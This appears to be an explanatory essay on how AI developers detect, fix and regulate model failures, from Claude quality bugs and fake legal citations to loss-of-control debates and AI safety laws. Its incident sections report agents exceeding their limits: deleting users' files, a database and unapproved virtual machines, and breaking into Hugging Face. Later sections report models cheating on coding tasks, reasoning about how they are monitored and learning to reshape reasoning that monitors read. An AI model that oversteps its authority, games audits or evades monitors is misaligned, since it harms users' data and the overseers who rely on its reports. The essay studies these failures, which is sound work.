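Three separate faults affected the systems that run Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's notice that one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and more of them in the last week. A second bug lasted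 from 26 August to 5 September. By 12 September, 38 days after the first fault appeared, the company had identified the causes and put fixes in place for all of them, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

One person can almost never establish that a chatbot has become slightly worse. Suppose that 5 percent of its answers are normally poor and a bug raises this to 6 percent. Someone who reads 20 answers should expect 1.2 poor ones instead of one. A developer that grades a million answers would find 60,000 poor ones instead of 50,000, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

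Anthropic's tests did not show the decline that users described. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so the final result could still pass. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which protected users but made examples of the fault harder to find. A developer can partly make up for this by regularly sending its own questions through the live service and comparing the answers with earlier ones.

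*Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026), a blog post for engineers, describes how Anthropic traced a month of complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes in the software around the model. One was a single line in the system prompt that lowered a test score by 3 percent.

User reports were valuable in both episodes. But regular users could compare new answers with earlier ones, and broken code often fails as soon as somebody runs it. A person who asks one question about an inheritance has no earlier answers to compare and no similarly quick test, so they may not notice an error.

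### Searching conversations for a worsening mood

OpenAI has tried to find errors without waiting for users to report them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a study, published in January, in which the company's models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The models looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, considered whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change, and then grouped the problems they found by theme.

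Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Some users complained openly. One asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet, and lost all their data because the code deleted entire rows. In other conversations, the only sign of a problem was a change of tone, and some faults appeared to be impossible for the user to notice.

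The doubling helps a developer decide where to look first, but most breaches may still be elsewhere. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 100,000 of a million conversations, and 2 percent of those contain a breach, compared with 1 percent of the rest. The first group would then contain 2,000 breaches and the second 9,000, so even a perfect search of the first would miss 82 percent of all breaches. The true difference between the groups could also be less than twofold, because annoyed users often explain what went wrong, which makes the breach easier for a model to find.

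This method necessarily misses errors that leave the user content. Someone given a wrong but welcome tax figure has no reason to become upset, and the flattery of April 2025 probably improved many users' moods. The method can also miss harm to other people. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking somebody for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the models flagged the conversation only because the user's messages to the other person expressed distress.

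More capable models were better at detecting problems. In conversations labelled by human experts, GPT-5 found more of the real problems than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models, and it raised fewer false alarms for a given level of detection. This is encouraging for faults that experts can recognise, but it doesn't show how many faults the experts overlooked.

OpenAI has another monitor that does not depend on mood. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, it checks whether agents built on the company's models interpret their instructions properly when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes, and it can stop them. The company warns that the monitor can miss problems and may raise an alert only after an action is complete. Misreading a request is also a different problem from understanding it but making an arithmetic error.

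### Invented citations

Lawyers have a strong reason to check the other side's work, so courts discover AI errors that would go unnoticed elsewhere. The best-known error is a citation to a case that does not exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such errors and had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

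New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models, but part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, about 940 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, so Charlotin would have found some 230 older cases since then, an increase of about a third. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. But at its current pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, and adding a third would still leave it well below the first.

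*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore leaves out fake citations that nobody checked and those that lawyers removed before a judge had to deal with them. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. That may be right about fake citations, but the database cannot establish how many there are.

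Fake citations are the easiest legal error to catch, since anyone can look up whether a case exists. Hicks describes mistakes that are harder to see, such as citing a real case for a point it doesn't make, relying on a decision that another court has set aside, or conceding something the client didn't need to concede. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute can catch that last mistake. If better models stop inventing cases but still make these mistakes, the number of recorded errors will fall faster than the harm from legal errors overall.

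Removing the obvious sign of an error can make the rest of it harder to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool without checking its citations and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The defendants caught this too, because they had a strong incentive to read the new brief closely.

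Some cases in England have involved AI-written text with no citation to check in a legal database. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into a statement that would make a judge weep and lead to the longest possible sentence.

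Scientific papers have no opposing lawyer to look for invented references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before journal review) with some references that matched no known work. They estimate that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions, so reviewers and editors missed most examples of an error that a single search can reveal. The researchers think that science, with its good indexes and several rounds of review, is probably a best case and that less structured kinds of work do worse.

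### Estimating the errors nobody has found

A developer can estimate the number of undetected errors without finding each one. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references against databases of published work. Some references match nothing for innocent reasons, such as an obscure source or a formatting problem. The share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022, then rose sharply, and the researchers treated the excess as invented. They estimate about 147,000 invented references for 2025 in the four collections they studied. This method doesn't show which references are fake, and it needs reliable data from before people used AI.

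Another method is to plant known errors and count how many of them reviewers catch, as in *EduPanel*. If reviewers catch 44 percent of the planted errors and also find 220 real ones, there are probably about 500 real errors in all. The estimate will be too low if the real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones.

A third uses two separate searches, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose that user reports identify 200 errors, an audit of the same period finds 150, and 30 errors appear on both lists. The audit found 30 of the 200 errors that users had reported, or 15 percent. If it also found 15 percent of all the others, its 150 errors are 15 percent of the total:

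total errors = errors users reported × errors the audit found / errors on both lists = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 320 different errors (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 of the estimated 1,000 are on neither list. The overlap of 30 is small enough that chance could noticeably change the estimate. If 24 errors had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would have been 1,250, and with 36 it would have been about 830.

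The more serious problem is that users and auditors tend to notice the same obvious errors. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, and a large overlap makes the total look small. Here is an example with 500 easy errors and 1,000 hard ones:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Reported by users | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Found by the audit | 90 | 60 | 150 |
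| On both lists | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Estimate from the formula | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The developer sees the same 200, 150 and 30 as before and again estimates 1,000 errors, but there are 1,500, so 1,180 are unseen rather than 680. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer, but the developer would have to know which errors are hard, and an estimate based on three shared errors is very unreliable. If there were also 10,000 errors that neither users nor auditors could recognise, none of the developer's counts or estimates would change.

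It helps if auditors choose conversations at random, because they then also read ones in which the user seemed satisfied, but they still have to recognise the errors. The best audits therefore check answers whether or not they look wrong. For tax questions, auditors can recalculate each figure with ordinary software, which will find a $50 error as easily as a $5,000 one.

A developer can run the same check before release, on thousands of invented taxpayers whose correct bills it already knows. Such a test is likely to reveal more of the errors that users cannot see than months of complaints would. A test for medical or legal advice is much harder to build, because experts may disagree about the right answer or learn it only years later. Having more users will not solve that problem if none of them can tell when the advice is wrong.

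## Failures that cannot be undone

If a chatbot gets someone's tax wrong, they can usually file a correction and get the money back once they notice. Other failures cause harm that cannot be undone, even if somebody notices at once. After such a failure, a developer can act only until the harm becomes permanent, which may take less than a second for a deleted file and several months for a weapon.

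### Deleted files and databases

In July 2026, software developers began reporting that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had erased their data while working as a coding agent. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three cases. In one, Joey Kudish said the model finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not asked for. It passed a wrong or incomplete file path to a second agent, which started deleting his home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. He recovered the files from backups.

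*危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) describes two cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' data. Bruno Lemos wanted sample data for testing his app, but the model ran tests that wiped his live database. It could not restore the database, but Lemos had copied it by hand an hour earlier. Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac and could not recover them. A message from the model said it had noticed the mistake and stopped the deletion, but by then most of the damage had happened.

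Lemos lost at most an hour of data and Shumer lost nearly everything, mainly because Lemos had a recent backup. Someone who backs up once a day loses 12 hours of work on average when an agent deletes their files, provided that the agent can't reach the backup. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* covers an earlier case in which the hosting service kept the backups where the same accident could destroy them, which created a risk of common-cause failure. The project had a written rule against destructive commands that nobody had requested, and the agent acknowledged breaking it. A backup that the agent has no permission to access is a better safeguard than a rule.

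OpenAI explained the deletions within days. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind its coding tool, Codex, said that most happened when users had given the model full access to their computers without isolating it (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to change the setting for the home directory's location so it could use a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even with full access.

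By 20 August, OpenAI had changed Codex so that a deletion command checks its target first, and had made full access harder to switch on by accident (Renascence, *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent*, 2026). These changes should prevent many similar deletions. They might not have protected Lemos's database, which the model wiped by running tests, and they cannot restore Shumer's files.

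OpenAI had seen this tendency before release. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests published on 26 June, describes a user at the company who approved the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers). When the model couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working folders. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions warning them not to overwrite users' data. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid doing so without those instructions, but the new model scored slightly lower than its predecessor at leaving such data alone. OpenAI advised users to supervise long coding jobs, but supervision does little to prevent this kind of loss because a single command can erase a disk.

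### Published model weights

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, but it can publish a corrected version, warn users and ask websites to stop hosting the old one. That works reasonably well for faults users dislike. Suppose a million people run a model that is bad at arithmetic, and 95 percent switch to the corrected version within a month. The other 50,000 still get wrong sums, but the developer has prevented most of the harm.

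An update works much less well if the model helps with something dangerous, because the people who want that help will keep the old version. They can also run it without the developer's filters and train it further so that it stops refusing. An update that reaches 95 percent of users may therefore reach almost none of the people who want dangerous help. Barak's case for detection, described in the section on software security, doesn't apply here either, since the developer never sees what people ask a downloaded model.

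The danger may also become apparent only after publication. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines asking an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works, and he shares the plans online. The design can easily be turned into a bomb, but he never thought to ask about that, and once the plans are everywhere, somebody will eventually work it out. Model weights are like those plans, except that their possible uses are even harder to list.

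The developer can delay the irreversible step of publishing the weights by first running the model on its own servers for several months, then publishing only if nothing serious emerges. But this trial period only tests the model with its safeguards on. Before publication, skilled testers should also try to remove the model's refusals and measure what it can then do.

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it and lets a hospital use it without sending patients' records to another company. For a model of modest ability, these benefits may easily outweigh the risk. As models become more capable, the possible harm grows, and the developer still cannot take the weights back.

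### Help with a biological weapon

Instructions for making a weapon also stay with whoever receives them, even if the model runs only on the developer's servers. But that person still has to obtain materials, make the weapon work and release it. This may take months and require more help, so there may still be time to prevent an attack. Detecting the misuse within three days could be quick enough here, although it would be too late to save a deleted disk.

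OpenAI designs its safeguards around this delay. It treats GPT-5.6 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and its rules require extra protection at that level. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. In the two larger versions, a separate system monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an answer partway. Other systems check for suspicious patterns across several conversations, and OpenAI plans to reserve the most sensitive abilities for trusted users.

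These barriers work best against someone who has to get past many of them. Suppose a person needs ten pieces of help to make a weapon, can't get them elsewhere, and has one attempt at each. If the safeguards have an independent 50 percent chance of stopping each request, the person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten. A universal jailbreak, which is a trick that works on nearly any request, removes most of that protection because a person who gets past the safeguards once can do so ten times. OpenAI searched automatically for such tricks, using as much computing as one A100 chip running for 80 years. When somebody reports a new one, the company reproduces it, blocks it and tests again.

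A patch stops the next person from using the same trick. If someone has already used it, the developer can close their account, save the records and alert the authorities. These steps help much more if the person still needs eight more answers than if they needed only one. Barak points out in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. A larger plot therefore probably gives investigators more chances to stop it. A contagious disease is an exception because it can keep spreading after a small release, and then vaccines and hospitals matter more than anything the AI developer does.

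### Losing control of AI

The most extreme irreversible failure would be a lasting loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them or install a patch to correct them. The developer might be able to switch the system off early on, but later it might have copied itself to other computers, or people might depend on it too heavily to turn it off.

AI researchers disagree about how likely this is, but some relatively optimistic ones take it seriously. Paul Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that an AI catastrophe could well look like a sudden coup, with little opportunity to resist. No such catastrophe has happened, so the debate about whether trial and error could prevent one relies more on arguments than on past cases.

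The "Eliezer" in Christiano's title is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In 2022, he attributed much of the difficulty to what he called the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems. But a weak system may behave well only because it cannot overpower its developers. Developers therefore have to assume that good behaviour in safe conditions will carry over to dangerous ones, where he expects new problems to appear. For example, a model might become able to deceive its testers, which could hide other problems, or a patch that works on a weak model might fail on a stronger one. Developers cannot test a system in dangerous conditions and then fix what goes wrong, because nobody would be left to fix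 it.

He thinks the problem can be solved, and he expects that people with unlimited retries would discover within a century which ideas work. But he thinks they will have only a few years, because other developers will soon be able to build equally dangerous systems and some of those developers will be less careful.

Repairing a system faster prevents only later failures, so it doesn't help if the first failure kills everyone. Yudkowsky's conclusion is hard to reject if a system capable of this is possible and earlier tests reveal little about it. Most of his critics dispute the claim about tests.

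### Problems that trial and error would miss

Wentworth argues that trial and error can fail for more ordinary reasons. He describes it as a loop in which people try a design, see what goes wrong, and improve it. He thinks humanity will probably survive if this loop works for AI, and that safety researchers should therefore concentrate on cases where it breaks.

Monitoring and fixing can fail when people are rewarded for hiding problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The easiest way to earn the money is to stop the programs from reporting errors. The dashboard then looks better, but customers have as much trouble as before, and more over time because nobody sees what needs fixing.

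Wentworth thinks training a model on people's ratings has the same effect. Raters mark down the faults they notice, so training removes these faults and leaves, or even rewards, the ones they overlook. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in April 2025 is a mild example, though users noticed the resulting flattery right away. He is more worried about faults that training makes harder to see.

People may also not know what to look for. No short laboratory test would have revealed the harm leaded petrol did to people's minds, because the effects took decades of widespread use to appear. An AI adviser could warn people about such a danger, but the warning would help only if they could tell good advice from bad. Wentworth compares people in this position to a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says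 it is for a magic ritual, the lord doesn't know enough to choose between them. To test the powder, he would have to mix explosives by following instructions he doesn't understand.

One objection is that large organisations have always hidden problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that killing everyone was hard with twentieth-century technology, however badly an organisation behaved. This is a fair reason not to take much comfort from the past, but it does not establish that AI's hidden problems will be deadly.

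### How much earlier experiments can teach

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as something that either works or fails. Training on ratings fixes some problems and hides others, so it may work up to a certain level of difficulty. Nobody knows whether aligning advanced AI is harder than that, and better methods could raise the limit.

Wentworth replied that companies already fix the faults that customers and engineers can see, so extra research on fixing such faults helps only if the problem is slightly too hard for ordinary commercial work. He thinks that is very unlikely, and puts the chance that trial and error fails to align advanced AI close to 100 percent. Ngo answered that the slightly-too-hard cases could be the best ones to work on even if they make up only 5 percent of the possibilities.

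OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT for users in distress fits Ngo's view better, because it removed many, but not all, of the undesirable answers. However, clinicians could recognise those faults, so they are poor evidence about the hidden faults Wentworth has in mind.

Christiano accepts that developers may get only one try at the critical moment, but he thinks they can learn a lot before then. For example, they can deliberately build small models that deceive people and find out which methods expose the deception. He also expects AI to improve gradually, so systems that are almost able to overpower humanity would come before any that could. Those earlier systems could help with safety research.

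Researchers would have to check that help, and Christiano thinks that checking an idea is much easier than producing it in nearly every field. The example of the medieval lord suggests the opposite. Each view holds for some kinds of work. A short program can confirm that a delivery route visits every address, but nobody could quickly confirm that a petrol additive is harmless over 40 years. Safety research includes both kinds of work, and an error in work that is hard to check could go unnoticed for a long time.

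Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary business failures won't force them to solve it. He also warns that there may be no "fire alarm", an event that convinces nearly everyone of the danger in time.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms estimates the odds of success for a hypothetical, extremely careful project that starts with a fairly capable AI system and tries, step by step, to make it reliably accept correction from people. He gives a 25 percent chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the project, 50 percent that deception does, and 70 percent that people turn out to be confused about what they want. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. Harms says these numbers are guesses. Multiplying them assumes the dangers are independent; if they overlapped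 as much as possible, the chance of success would be 30 percent. Harms considers the attempt reckless at these odds, but not certain to fail.

Wentworth objects that training rewards a model for appearing to have searched its own thinking for bad intentions, whether or not it has. Harms compares the model to a student who passes a series of varied and increasingly hard algebra tests. The student might be cheating, but each pass makes it more likely that they understand algebra. Wentworth thinks people who rely on indirect tests like these are usually wrong about what the tests measure.

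In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues instead that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. The damage such a system can do, he says, depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state among stronger ones. As long as people who want to prevent harm control much more AI than those who want to cause it, he expects them to discover dangerous technologies first and prepare defences, so that humanity's survival would not depend on getting any single attempt right.

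Barak's argument depends on most of the powerful systems being aligned. Developers train their models in similar ways, so one mistaken method could leave many of them misaligned at once. Systems that are supposed to be separate may also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. Barak does not rule out massive harm. His argument gives reason to think extinction is less likely, but little reassurance about disasters that kill a million people.

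### Anthropic's plan to catch misalignment and start again

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay from Anthropic, is the strongest proposal for relying on trial and error despite these objections. It gives its author's own opinions, but the approach had already shaped major parts of the company's safety research. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay concerns models about as capable as human experts, which could soon do much of the work of AI research and would be able to sabotage it.

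The developer first trains the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. At several points during training, staff audit it with many methods at once. They may examine its internal activity, put it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, or question it outside its usual role as an assistant. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, such as a badly designed reward. They then go back to a version from before the fault, change the training and try again.

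Once a version passes, the developer releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it. If a serious warning sign appears at this stage, the developer searches for a cause again. If attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer is supposed to change its plan and explain why alignment seems unachievable. Much of this is incident response carried out during training, when fewer people are exposed.

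Looking for the cause is meant to avoid the mistake of Wentworth's executive, who removed the symptom and left the problem. Anthropic took this approach on a small scale with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and changed the training, which reduced the cheating but did not end it.

The plan's main premise is that if a model is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known method could probably reveal this in time. The essay also assumes that ordinary training might produce a misaligned model, that existing methods can produce an aligned one, and that nobody will soon understand alignment well enough to predict which kind training will produce. For the plan to work, the loop must also finish after a reasonable number of attempts, and any model that passes must be aligned.

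To support the main premise, the essay points out that a model would have to keep its intention from ever showing in its written reasoning or internal activity, even under extensive testing. It would also have to tell real opportunities from many fake ones while people regularly checked its work. The essay argues that a half-dozen well-built methods should be enough to catch such a model, though none would be reliable alone.

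The essay adds that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release would clearly have missed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because misalignment that no available test could reveal would probably go unnoticed.

The author is frank about other weaknesses:

- Warning signs may be ambiguous, because an error and a deliberate bad act can look alike.
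- Each new attempt may mean discarding expensive training, and competitors may not wait.
- A model much better than people at reasoning about AI safety could find ways around the audits that no human tester would think of.
- Using the same audits repeatedly makes them less trustworthy, since a developer that keeps changing its training until the audits pass may end up with a model that is good at passing audits.

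Another proposal is for researchers who know every audit to try to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes them all. If they succeed, the audits are inadequate, but failure is only modestly reassuring because they can try only a few of the many ways a model might be misaligned.

### How many misaligned models would pass

The quality of the audits strongly affects how many misaligned models pass. Suppose a developer makes 100 training attempts, half of them produce a misaligned model, and the audits catch 90 percent of those and never reject an aligned one. Then 50 aligned models and five misaligned ones pass, so about 9 percent of the models that pass are misaligned. If repeated use of the audits lowers their detection rate to 50 percent, 25 misaligned models pass along with the 50 aligned ones, and the misaligned share rises to a third.

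| Training attempts that produce a misaligned model | Misaligned share of passing models if audits catch 99% | If audits catch 90% | If audits catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 33% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 47% | 82% |

The training matters as much as the audits. If 90 percent of training attempts produce a misaligned model and audits catch nine in ten of those models, a model that passes still has a nearly even chance of being misaligned.

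A developer doesn't know which row it is in, but it can use failed audits to estimate this. With 90 percent detection, five consecutive failures would happen about 2 percent of the time if half of attempts were misaligned, and about 35 percent of the time if nine in ten were. A developer that initially thought the two cases equally likely should now be about 95 percent confident that it is in the worse one. If its sixth attempt passes, the model still has about a 42 percent chance of being misaligned. These figures assume that the failures didn't help the developer improve its later attempts. The plan depends on such improvement, so the developer would need good evidence of it.

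A shared weakness limits how much extra audits can help, as it does with other layered defences. Six independent methods that each catch half of misaligned models would together miss only 1.6 percent. But if one misaligned model in ten can get past all six, perhaps because it can detect any kind of test, the methods together miss about 11 percent, slightly more than in the table's 90 percent column.

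Anthropic expects that with excellent versions of all its proposed methods, a developer could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without damaging them much. With only two or three methods and bad luck, a handful of repetitions could do serious damage. Few people could say in advance which case applies, so a developer would be wise to save some audits for the final version.

A misaligned model may not cause a catastrophe, and monitoring after release gives the developer another chance to catch it. Suppose monitoring stops four out of five misaligned models before they do serious harm. With the original 9 percent, just under 2 percent of released models would get past both checks. That would be a good result for a fault like flattery but a very poor one for harm that is permanent and affects everyone, particularly since the chance of at least one such model getting through would rise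 to about 17 percent over ten releases.

### Whether developers detected the failures of 2026 in time

The incidents of 2026 support part of the plan's premise. In most known cases, the agents left plenty of evidence in their records or written reasoning, so existing methods could have revealed what they were doing. OpenAI describes its models' actions during the Hugging Face incident as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

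But OpenAI was not running its best monitors on those tests, and it learned of the break-in only about a week later, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. In the case of the deleted files, OpenAI detected the behaviour in advance but released the model anyway because serious failures seemed rare. Methods for detecting problems help only if developers use them and act on what they find.

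These incidents also tested the premise only against fairly simple misbehaviour. OpenAI grades its models' misaligned actions on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than its predecessor. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, OpenAI had not seen the model take any. Most of the agents in these incidents broke limits while carrying out a task. The incidents therefore give little indication of how easily people would catch a model with a lasting plan to deceive them.

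Some measurements suggest this may get harder. In several alignment tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned more often than GPT-5.5 about how it would be graded or monitored. OpenAI also tested whether its models could follow instructions to change how they write their private reasoning, since a model with that ability might hide its intentions from a monitor. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.4 percent of the time. The rate is still very low, and on average monitors could learn about as much from the new model's reasoning as from the old one's. But the rate roughly tripled from one model to the next, so it should continue to be measured.

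### When small failures warn of large ones

At least one user had reported this kind of failure before Shumer lost his files in July. In March 2026, the user wrote in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, that an earlier model had gone far beyond the project folder it was supposed to tidy and erased 700 gigabytes from their laptop. They suggested extra safeguards for deletions. Nobody seems to have confirmed the account, and the technical cause may have been different. OpenAI did not add its check on deletion commands until August.

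A small failure is a useful warning when a larger one would have the same cause. An agent that deletes the wrong folder on a laptop could delete the wrong folder on a hospital's server, and a safeguard that prevents one will probably prevent the other. The warning also has to reach someone with the authority and time to act on it. OpenAI had several warnings about its agents before the Hugging Face break-in, and Boeing had one before the 737 MAX crashes, when a test pilot took ten seconds to respond to a fault in the simulator.

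The number of small failures is a less reliable guide to the risk of serious ones. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 minor unauthorised actions in a year and ten serious ones. The company trains the agents to stop doing whatever its staff have noticed, which removes 99 percent of the minor actions and none of the serious ones. The next year's total falls from 10,010 to 110, although the danger is unchanged. The company has also lost most of its warnings, because there are now ten minor actions for each serious one instead of 1,000.

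Some large failures might have no smaller version. A slow harm like that of leaded petrol may go unnoticed until it has affected millions of people. A model that understood its situation might behave well while people could still correct it, and its record would then look the same as an aligned model's. Developers would learn nothing about such a model by waiting for small incidents. They would have to build deceptive models on purpose, as Christiano suggests, and test whether their audits can catch them.

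## What laws and company policies require before and after release

The European Union, California and New York all have laws on the most advanced general-purpose models, though New York's has not yet taken effect. The laws require developers to explain by release day how they have handled a model's risks, and to report certain incidents afterwards. None requires government approval before release.

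### What developers must do before release

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the code decides how much risk it will accept, adds a safety margin, and promises to release a model only if its risk meets that standard.

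By the time it releases the model, the developer must send the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules, a report justifying its decision. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator reads the complete case for its safety.

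The code also covers patches, which weaken the evidence gathered before them. If a developer deliberately makes a change to a released model that materially undermines the original justification for releasing it, the developer must repeat the full assessment before releasing the change. But the developer decides whether a change meets that threshold. OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025, before the code existed, so it would probably have treated the update as routine even if the code had applied.

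California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as milder than SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer of such models with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. With each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, including any the public never sees.

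The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's requirements. It also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate these models in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement does not amount to a licence.

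Neither these laws nor the EU code sets a numerical failure rate. The numbers in the laws refer to the size of a model, a company or a disaster. The code calls for developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can answer with "moderate" or "unlikely". Aviation regulators don't ask for a failure rate for software either, but they demand detailed evidence about its design, which nobody can yet supply for a large model.

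### What they must report afterwards

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incidents | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline starts when the developer | Learns that its model was involved | Discovers the incident | Determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
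| Status in December 2026 | In use since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The EU code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. They have 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Developers must report an incident even if they only reasonably suspect that the model led to the harm.

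California and New York define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

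Both laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

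The EU can impose much larger fines than New York. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

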